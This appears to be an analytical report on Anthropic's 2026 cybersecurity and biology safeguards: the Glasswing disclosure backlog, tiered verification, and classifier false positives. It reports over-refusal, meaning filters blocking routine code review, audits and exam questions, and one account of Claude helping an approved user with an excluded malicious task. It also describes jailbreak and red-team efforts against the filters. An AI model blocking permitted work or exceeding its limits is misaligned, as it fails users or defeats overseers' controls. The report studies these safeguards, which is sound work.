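Anthropic stated its reasoning most directly in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It wrote that Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

The argument depends on the fact that a software flaw needs to be fixed only once. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a hole in Windows and closes it, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who will never get access to the model. A restricted model can therefore protect defenders who can't use it, as long as its users maintain software that other people depend on. This is a much better reason for choosing a few large companies than their size or reputation.

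But after defenders find a flaw, somebody has to confirm it and report it to the maintainer, who has to write a patch, which users then have to install. Suppose attackers get an equally good model *L* days after defenders do. If defenders find a flaw on day *t* and the remaining steps take *R* days, the flaw is fixed before attackers get the model only if *t + R* is less than *L*. Mythos made *t* small for a great many flaws at once, but it shortened *R* much less, because *R* includes the time before somebody reads the report.

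Any flaw still unfixed on day *L* is as exposed as if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at the start. So the restriction's value depends on how many serious flaws defenders fix before then, and the number they find is a poor guide to that.

### How much defenders have repaired

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what its models find in open-source software, and Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it in November. Of 37,966 findings by 2 November, 7,349 had reached the ledger. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn left 5,276. The ledger marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity called the result a "staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months,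 Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

The figure of 217 is too low, though. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger, according to *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German AI news site KIberblick. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed about 200 flaws between September and November, up from the total of 421 that Garrity himself quoted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity also argues that repairs have stalled, but he relies on the ledger, which gained only 15 fixes in those two months.

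Even so, the 629 patched flaws are only 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported by then. On 22 May the dashboard showed 97 patched out of 1,596, as Coopersmith noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Maintainers therefore fixed just over three a day between May and November, and at that pace they would need nearly four years to fix the rest.

That projection is crude. Anthropic sent many of the reports only in the autumn, so more patches should follow, and some reports describe flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 25 of them by early November. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious a flaw is, which takes up time that volunteers could have spent on more serious ones. Garrity found that Claude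 rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Anthropic says that people can't keep up with the model. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by 8 October. The same day, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

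The ledger doesn't cover the flaws that Glasswing's members fix in their own products, and those fixes may well be the larger part of the benefit. By May, members had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, but Anthropic didn't say how many they had fixed. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single Firefox version, more than are marked as fixed in the entire ledger. This suggests that an organisation with paid engineers can fix flaws much faster than the volunteers who maintain most open-source projects.

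Another figure from May fits the argument less well. Business customers using Claude Security had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic had not withheld. Anthropic attributed the speed to these companies fixing their own code. If so, repair depends less on having the best model than on having staff who can change the software.

AI may eventually speed up the repair of vulnerabilities as well as their discovery, but in one test, both models often failed to fix them completely. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious vulnerabilities to patch, using the reduced safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to vetted users. The models closed some routes of attack and left others open, or changed how the program behaved. The test didn't include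 Mythos, which might do better.

Garrity also doubts the danger because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities he attributes to Anthropic. That count doesn't show what attackers could do with an equally good model, because Anthropic was restricting the model and maintainers have already patched many of the flaws. The count would also be low if the restriction had given defenders enough of a head start.

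His point about duplicates is more troubling for Anthropic. He believes the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to discover the flaw first. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to over 1,600 in November. If he is right about the cause, people without Mythos have been finding many of the same flaws, and attackers could have found them too.

### How long the lead lasts

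An equally capable open-weight model would end the head start. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete.

Those estimates concern general ability, and the gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

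If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open-weight model would have been due between early October and early November 2026. Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November therefore roughly shows how much open-source maintainers could fix in that time. They had repaired 629 flaws and still had about 4,500 reports to deal with. Anthropic's reviewers hadn't checked most of the other candidate flaws. Many of those will turn out to be trivial or wrong, but a few serious ones would be enough for an attacker.

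Users may still be vulnerable after a patch is released because, as Anthropic warns, they may not have installed it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program to see what the patch changed.

Defenders' lead could also shrink. If open-weight models came as close to the frontier in cybersecurity as Kimi K3.1 Pro has in general ability, restricting access would give defenders barely 90 days, the time security researchers conventionally allow a maintainer to respond to a flaw before they publish it. Attackers would not have to wait for open weights if they can bypass the safeguards on another company's hosted model, as British testers did with GPT-5.5.

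Anthropic can reply that vetted defenders keep their lead because they have a better model by the time attackers catch up with the old one. It has already moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. This helps with flaws that only the newer model can find, but not with the backlog of flaws that have been found and not yet repaired, which grows with each new model.

Giving a model early to people who can repair widely used software is still well worthwhile. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank, and the maintainers fixed it. But going by the figures, after the first few months defenders seem to gain more from extra engineers than from extra secrecy. Anthropic has begun to act on this by offering free scanning for open-source projects and $35 million in credits for groups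 that help secure them.

### Three tiers of verification

The Cyber Verification Program began in April as a smaller scheme for security professionals whose work was interrupted by the filters on Anthropic's public models. It had a single level of access. When the security company Cycode joined, it explained that approved users could do dual-use work, but activities with almost no legitimate purpose stayed blocked.

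On 6 October Anthropic merged the Cyber Verification Program with Glasswing and divided it into three tiers. The company acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its public models "block most cyber work", so a defender who does more than routine code review may need approval. The change also opened Mythos 5.1 to a wider group. Until then, only some vetted American organisations could use it, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

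The main rules come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
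| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also an accreditation, track record or proof of a security programme | Also authority to test such systems, and the work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos, and each higher tier has fewer blocks. Anthropic still prohibits some activities for everyone, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

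The security requirements rise with the tier. Defense applicants must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days. Red Team applicants must also run background checks on staff, use devices that the organisation controls and restrict outgoing network traffic. Anthropic relies partly on organisations' own attestations that these controls are in place. Every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts towards the seat limit, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within it.

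Members must normally let Anthropic retain their requests and the model's answers, which it monitors for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the records in cloud systems they control.

Anthropic reviews every Specialized application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It doesn't say in its rules whether officials can veto an applicant. The arrangement makes some sense for American power grids, but a team testing a European grid would have to justify its application to a foreign government, and might have to describe weaknesses in its own country's infrastructure to do so.

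Existing Glasswing members move into this top tier, including the organisations Anthropic picked in the spring. In April the company suggested that an independent body might eventually be the ideal place to run such large security projects, but six months later Anthropic was still choosing the members, now with the government's help.

### Two applicants

Two hypothetical applicants show how the criteria work. One is an independent researcher who lives on the bounties companies pay for finding flaws in their software. The other is a firm that three penetration testers founded eight months ago after leaving a large consultancy.

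The researcher can apply from an ordinary paid plan. She shows a passport, may have to take a live selfie, describes her work and should hear back in about two days. If Anthropic approves her, she gets Mythos 5.2 with the Defense safeguards. But if she joined OpenAI's programme as an individual, she would get the same restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra as everybody else.

Her difficulties start when she wants to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Defense Access covers confirming a vulnerability, but developing an exploit requires the Red Team tier, which individuals can't apply for, however good their record. She could register a company. Anthropic accepts a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability as sufficient proof of a testing firm's work, but the credit must be in the firm's name. Hers are in her own name, so she would have to find another flaw and have it credited to the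 company.

The three testers can apply for Red Team Access, but they have no industry accreditation and no discoveries in the firm's name. Anthropic therefore wants four things from them:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about their services
- at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security
- a client reference, or a redacted contract or test report, from the past 12 months

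They don't meet the first requirement and must wait four months, though they can use Defense Access in the meantime if they qualify for it. An established competitor needs only one piece of evidence, such as an accreditation it already holds or membership of an international association of security teams.

Even with Red Team Access, the firm could use Claude only on its own systems. It would need a second approval, which takes about a week, to test a client's systems, and it could give the client only finished work that its own staff had reviewed. Established firms have to meet the same requirements, but they are more likely to have someone whose job is to handle such applications.

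Anthropic has good reasons for some of these rules. A criminal could quickly register a company, but would find it much harder to produce a year-old business, two certified employees and a real client. Accreditation bodies also spare Anthropic some of the checking. But the evidence mostly measures how long a firm has existed and how well known it is. The three testers are no less skilled or honest than they were at the consultancy, where they could have had access through their employer.

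Approval also has commercial value. Cycode announced its membership publicly, and a client choosing between two firms may well prefer the one Anthropic has verified. A new firm can therefore lose work because it lacks both the model and the endorsement, but it needs recent work to qualify. The seat limits are one of the few rules that favour small firms, since a team of three doesn't need 75 seats.

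### Approval and its limits

A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. In the "Appeals" section of an earlier version of the programme's help page, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw an approved applicant's access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition ties withdrawal to misconduct, but Anthropic decides whether the misconduct took place.

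In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), security researcher Graham Helton described getting approved in the programme's first weeks. In April, Claude refused to help him look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool and directed him to the verification form. Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days later but still excluded some plainly malicious uses. Claude then helped him with something in the excluded category anyway, so he concluded that the remaining limits were more a suggestion than a firm control. He also thought the verification itself wasn't very robust.

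This is one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic has since rewritten the programme. But it shows that the same system can block a harmless question from someone outside the programme and then allow a forbidden request from a member. If limits after approval are that loose, the programme protects against misuse mainly by identifying its members, which deters them.

Helton compares this with banking, where American law can hold a bank responsible if it deliberately ignores what criminal customers do with their money. He suspects that AI companies could face similar claims after an attack using their models, and says it is unclear whether Anthropic checks identities for safety or to protect itself in court. Either motive would lead to the same form at the start, but a company concerned mainly with lawsuits would have less reason to watch what members do afterwards, since a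 record of a passport check may help in court even if it didn't prevent the attack.

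## The cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5 and its false positives

Most users never apply to a verification programme and use the models Anthropic sells to everyone. When the company put its strongest model on general sale in June 2026, it added a filter that checks every conversation for signs of hacking and sends suspicious requests to a weaker model. Attackers have found the filter hard to get past, but it also stops a lot of harmless work, which Anthropic expected and accepted.

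### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. They cost the same, about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous flagship, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had safety classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Another safeguard limited AI research, at first without notice to users. Mythos 5 went only to the partners in Project Glasswing, for whom Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards.

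According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A *probe* screens all traffic by reading Claude's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Suspicious traffic goes to a separate language model trained to decide whether to block it, taking the probe's verdict into account. Anthropic trained this second-stage model on examples of forbidden conversations and on jailbreaks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that Claude carries out by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

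When the filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. API developers get a refusal unless they have turned on this fallback. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the notice went into a separate log entry, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered them.

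The fallback to Opus 4.8 takes away most of the new model's ability to write attacks, but little of its ability to reproduce flaws that someone has already described. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's tests support this for writing attacks. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. But Opus 4.8 reproduced known flaws from a description 78.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5.

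### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find too | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
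| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

The high-risk category includes the daily work of penetration testers and bug hunters. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It planned to block both until it had better ways of limiting access to people it could trust. In the meantime, it recommended that security professionals use Opus 4.8 through the Cyber Verification Program. People Anthropic had already vetted were therefore better off using the weaker model for this work until the company opened Mythos to more applicants in October.

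The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

With a wider margin, the filter misses fewer dangerous requests. Jailbreaks also become less useful. Many of them only get a user slightly past the filter, so the requests they unblock are usually harmless ones within the margin.

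Anthropic also wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it launched the model in June with an imprecise filter rather than waiting for a more precise one. This gave people in other fields access sooner, but people whose work resembles hacking had to deal with the filter's false positives.

Anthropic's count of false positives leaves out some of the harmless requests that its filter blocks. In its summary of the safeguards on Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". A blocked request from a penetration tester with a signed contract doesn't count, because Anthropic meant to block penetration testing, even though the request is as harmless as a question about debugging. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that could be true even if the filter still blocks such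 testers as often as before.

### Attempts to get past the filter

The filter performs very well against attackers who don't try to evade it. Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, which gives a model up to 300 turns to write an attack on a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic announced at the launch that an outside bug bounty had produced no *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks, in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that participants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts, from which Anthropic estimated the hours, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, all unsuccessful. Participants in both contests couldn't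 rewind a conversation after a block. They also lacked API access, which a real attacker could have, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily.

The UK's AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably complete a long one. Trajectory Labs, another group of testers, used Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. They had developed their method on an earlier version of the filter and needed five days to adapt it.

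Anthropic expected the filter to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The company relies on noticing attackers in that time, which is one reason it keeps every Fable 5 conversation for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning in AI systems, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this retention would have left its secret questions with Anthropic.

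The best evidence that the new filter adds protection comes from a test in which Anthropic used the same automated attacker on several models. The attacker could break a task into small pieces and start again whenever the filter blocked it. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The tasks were simple, and some had legitimate uses.

### Harmless work that the filters stopped

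Anthropic's main measure of the burden on users is the share of Fable 5 sessions that involve a fallback, which it puts at fewer than 5%. This covers all the classifiers and includes justified blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Outside testers found higher figures on demanding material. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks that make up Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI, another testing firm, saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

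Vals AI also scored the same results in two ways. With Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, Fable 5 came second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 93.18%. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, Fable 5 fell to 94th place with 55.56%.

The difference means that the filters blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Opus 4.8 must have answered that share correctly after Fable 5 refused, and Fable 5 may have refused others that Opus 4.8 got wrong. These are exam questions, so the great majority of those refusals prevented no harm.

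GPQA is a poor measure of the cybersecurity filter, though. Its questions cover biology, chemistry and physics, so most of the drop presumably comes from the biology and chemistry filter. A chart in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* is more relevant because it shows fallbacks on 100% of ProgramBench, a test of programming ability.

The score of 93.18% also shows that a fallback can have little effect on results, since Opus 4.8 is good enough for many exam questions. The effect seems larger on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filters had diverted work to Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

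Security workers describe blocks on ordinary requests. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, discusses a report on tests of Fable 5. She said the model refused the prompt "review the code for security issues" when testers gave it deliberately insecure code. Careful programmers ask for such a review before they release software.

Shortly before the launch, the developer yurukusa (2026), in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, collected complaints about Anthropic's earlier filters from users of the Opus models. The filters had blocked engineers installing software on their own circuit boards, administrators running routine audit commands, and programmers trying to secure their own products. According to yurukusa, The Register had counted two or three such reports a month in mid-2025 and over 30 in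 April 2026, though the number of people using Claude Code probably grew as well.

yurukusa says the filter becomes more sensitive as security terms accumulate in a session, until it blocks even the message "ok". The user then has to start a new session and pay to rebuild the lost context. yurukusa sells a newsletter about these problems and is inferring the mechanism from outside, but 10a Labs, a firm that tested the safeguards for Anthropic, noticed something similar. It found that Fable's classifiers picked up a broader pattern once enough pieces appeared together. That helps catch an attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking steps, but someone who works on security software all day may produce the same pattern.

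Anthropic later made the filter stricter. After Amazon researchers reported a way round it in June, the company trained a new classifier and acknowledged that this would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Why most flags are wrong

When attackers are rare, even a very accurate filter flags mostly harmless users. For illustration, suppose Fable 5 receives 10 million requests, and the filter catches 99% of the malicious ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones.

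| | 1 in 100,000 is malicious | 1 in 100 is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 100 | 100,000 |
| Malicious requests flagged | 99 | 99,000 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 99,999 | 99,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 0.1% | 50% |

The filter has the same error rates in both cases. But when only 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, it blocks about 1,010 harmless requests for every malicious one. To make half of its flags correct by improving the filter alone, Anthropic would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.001%. That seems out of reach if attackers and defenders often type the same words.

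This is the statistical argument for sorting users by risk first. A company that can separate high-risk users from low-risk ones can filter the high-risk group strictly and leave the other group mostly alone.

An identity check, however, mainly picks out people who are probably honest, not the high-risk group. Suppose verified professionals send 60,000 of the 99,999 harmless requests that the filter flags, and none of the malicious ones. Exempting them would spare those 60,000 requests without letting any more attackers through, but only 99 of the remaining 40,098 flags would be correct, or about 1 in 400. Verification greatly helps those who pass, but everyone else is as likely to run into the filter as before, including honest people who don't qualify, such as an independent researcher who can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier.

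### When blocking is worth the mistakes

A filter that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000 can still be worth having if the attacks it stops would do enough damage. Let *p* be the chance that a request is malicious, given everything the company knows about the request and the user. Let *B* be the cost of blocking a harmless request, and *H* the harm prevented by blocking a malicious one. On average, blocking prevents harm worth *pH* and imposes a cost of *(1 − p)B*. The company should therefore block when *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)B*, which means when

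*p / (1 − p) > B / H*

The left side is the odds that the request is malicious. In the illustration with rare attackers, a flagged request has odds of about 1 to 1,010, so blocking it makes sense if *H* is more than 1,010 times *B*. If a wrong block costs a user $10 in lost time, blocking a malicious request must prevent more than $10,100 of damage on average. That's plausible for requests to write ransomware but much less plausible for requests to scan a public website.

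*H* includes only harm that the attacker couldn't have caused with other tools. Anthropic reasons in the same way when it tries to block searches for flaws that only its model can find, while allowing searches for flaws that many models can find. It also grades jailbreaks this way. Anthropic argues that a jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

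A blocked user still gets an answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, so *B* and *H* both shrink to the difference between the two models. Anthropic's tests suggest this difference is huge for writing exploits and small for reproducing known flaws. The filter is therefore much easier to justify for exploits than for the ordinary code reviews that also trigger it.

The rule gives strange results when *H* is very large. Suppose somebody argues that a single malicious request could lead to a $1 billion disaster. If *B* is $10, the company should block any request with odds of at least 1 to 100 million of being malicious. In the illustration, the filter misses one malicious request among the 9.9 million it lets through, so even a request that passes has odds of about 1 to 9.9 million. That is well above the threshold, so the company would have to block every request. Anthropic followed a milder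 version of this reasoning in biology, where it accepted many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic.

One answer is that $1 billion is the harm in the worst case, while *H* is the average harm over all malicious requests. Most attackers aim to do less damage, or would fail even with the model's help. If one malicious request in 10,000 would lead to the disaster and the rest would do no damage, *H* is $100,000 and the threshold is 1 to 10,000. The company should then keep blocking flagged requests and let the others through.

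*H* also falls as other models catch up. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI estimates, they should reach Fable 5's June level around the end of the year. Blocking Fable 5 would then prevent little harm, and a safety margin that was right at launch would be too wide.

*B* can also be much larger than a few minutes of lost time. A defender whose request the filter blocks may fail to find a flaw that an attacker uses a month later. The filter's mistake then harms other people, just as a missed attack would, so a company that counts the harm from missed attacks has to count this harm as well.

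These limits help only if the company estimates *H* honestly. Anyone can justify any block by naming a large enough disaster, so a company that relies on a very large *H* should publish how it arrived at the figure and let outsiders dispute it.

### Costs that an average hides

A fallback rate below 5% across all sessions can coexist with a much higher rate for security workers, because most sessions have nothing to do with security and pull the average down. Suppose, again as an illustration, that security workers account for 2% of sessions and that 60% of their sessions involve a fallback, compared with 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is then about 3.2%, even though security workers encounter a fallback in most of their sessions.

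When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA score fell by almost 38 percentage points. A biology laboratory or security firm that looked only at the index would badly underestimate how much the filters would affect its work.

An average also gives every session the same weight, so an interrupted review of a hospital's software counts no more than an interrupted chat about homework. The average can improve even if the filter doesn't, because security workers who keep running into the filter may take their work to another company's model, and their sessions then drop out of the figures.

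A breakdown by account would be more informative. Anthropic could report, for example, what share of customers see a fallback in more than half of their sessions. It would only need to count fallbacks for each account, without knowing anyone's profession.

False positives are also easier for a company to tolerate when they affect only a small group of customers. Most customers never notice the filter, so they have no reason to complain. Those who do complain work in a few professions, and Anthropic can offer them verification instead of improving the filter.

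### The pause on new releases

If a more capable model can do more damage, *H* rises and the threshold for blocking falls, so a company with the same classifier has to block more harmless requests. To avoid this, it needs a classifier that separates attackers from defenders more accurately or a model that can do less damage.

Anthropic tried the second approach with Claude Opus 5. It kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training, and the model's filter triggers less often than Fable 5's, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity, so Anthropic instead chose a wider safety margin for it while working on more accurate classifiers. The model's filter still triggers more often than Opus 5's.

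By November Anthropic no longer thought its classifiers were good enough for the next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches, and it has no fixed end date because it depends on the quality of the classifiers.

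In June Anthropic dealt with an imprecise filter by widening the margin and releasing the model anyway, and it could have done so again. Its decision to wait suggests that a wider margin was no longer enough, either because too many attacks would still get through or because the model would be of too little use to too many people.

The pause also gives Anthropic a much stronger commercial reason to build a more accurate filter than complaints from security workers did. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, most customers got a better model, and people in a few professions put up with the blocks. Now nobody in the general public gets the new models, so Anthropic loses sales from all of its customers until it has a better filter.

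## The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

The biology filter that Anthropic launched on Fable 5 in June 2026 let very little through, unlike the cybersecurity filter launched with it, which allowed most ordinary programming. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions instead, even when people just wanted to understand a lab result. Two months later Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules and removed most of these blocks. Scientists who work on viruses, toxins or new drugs still need Anthropic's approval to use its strongest model for that research.

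### Why Anthropic blocked nearly everything

On earlier models, Anthropic's filters blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer certain" this was enough. It feared that well-resourced groups would use the model for dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. By August it was more definite, writing that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift".

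The example Anthropic published at the launch comes from gene therapy, which can use the shell of a simple virus to carry genetic material into a patient's cells. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the shell's assembly. The company Dyno Therapeutics had developed the variants but not published them, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Anthropic hadn't trained its Mythos-class models for this task, yet they did better than sophisticated software built for work on proteins. Anthropic worries that the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

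This result is relevant to uplift because it compares the model with other tools a scientist might use, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons. Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this context. Somebody designing a weapon would have to get harder traits right and then make the virus in a laboratory. The test also measured the model working alone, so it doesn't show how much further a person would get with the model's help.

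A narrower filter would have had to tell medical research from weapons research, even though the two can look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker could therefore claim to be developing a treatment.

Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. A filter on one company's model seems a weak defence against a government, which can employ its own specialists, run open-weight models and set up a convincing research company. The filter is probably more effective against a small group with some scientific training but no institutional support.

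### What the trials found

Test scores alone are weak evidence of uplift, because they measure what a model knows, and an attacker would still have to use that knowledge. Epoch AI points out that models now get close to full marks on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, well above human experts. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* draws on more practical tests, such as solving lab problems and writing code to run lab equipment, and finds that scores have clearly risen with successive models.

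Controlled trials with human participants come closer to measuring uplift.

In early 2026, Hong and colleagues reported the larger of two laboratory trials with novices. Their 153 participants attempted tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. Those with language models did about 1.4 times as well as those without, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models making novices somewhat worse or more than doubling their success. Romero-Severson and colleagues also saw a slight benefit in a 2025 trial with only ten participants. In both trials the novices lacked basic laboratory skills, and wrong answers from the models sometimes slowed them down.

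Models help novices far more with work on a computer. In another trial, novices with access to several models were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, so they apparently did not use all of the models' help.

Trained biologists benefit too. In a trial of 33 biologists with doctorate-level training, Anthropic found that those using its models scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that general biologists working with Mythos matched specialists in the relevant field, and took 16 hours to do analysis that would have taken an estimated 72.5 working days.

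These were all exercises on paper or on a computer. No published trial seems to have tested whether a model helps experts in the laboratory, although experts would need the least help to become dangerous.

Trials like these provide little evidence about what a rare, skilled attacker could do. Suppose 75 people try a task with a model's help and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be almost 4%, because a rate that high would produce 75 failures in a row about one time in 20. Recruiting more novices would narrow the range of plausible rates for novices, but it wouldn't show how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

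A more useful trial would recruit people at several skill levels, give them a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work, and record the step at which each person gets stuck. If a model helped trained biologists past the steps that normally stop them, that would be a warning even if novices gained nothing. Researchers would also have to repeat the trial often. The published laboratory trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic has since previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly. That ability could eventually help a novice more than better written instructions would.

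So there is fairly good evidence that recent models help trained people plan, but only poor evidence on whether a model could enable anyone to carry out an attack. Anthropic's later tests fit this reading. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 is more capable in biology than Mythos 5 but still falls short of the next risk tier in Anthropic's safety policy. The "significant uplift" that justified the filter was evidently below that tier too.

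### The August revision

Anthropic trains the biology classifier using a written *constitution*, a set of rules that separates allowed requests from blocked ones. Over several weeks in the summer, it rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model.

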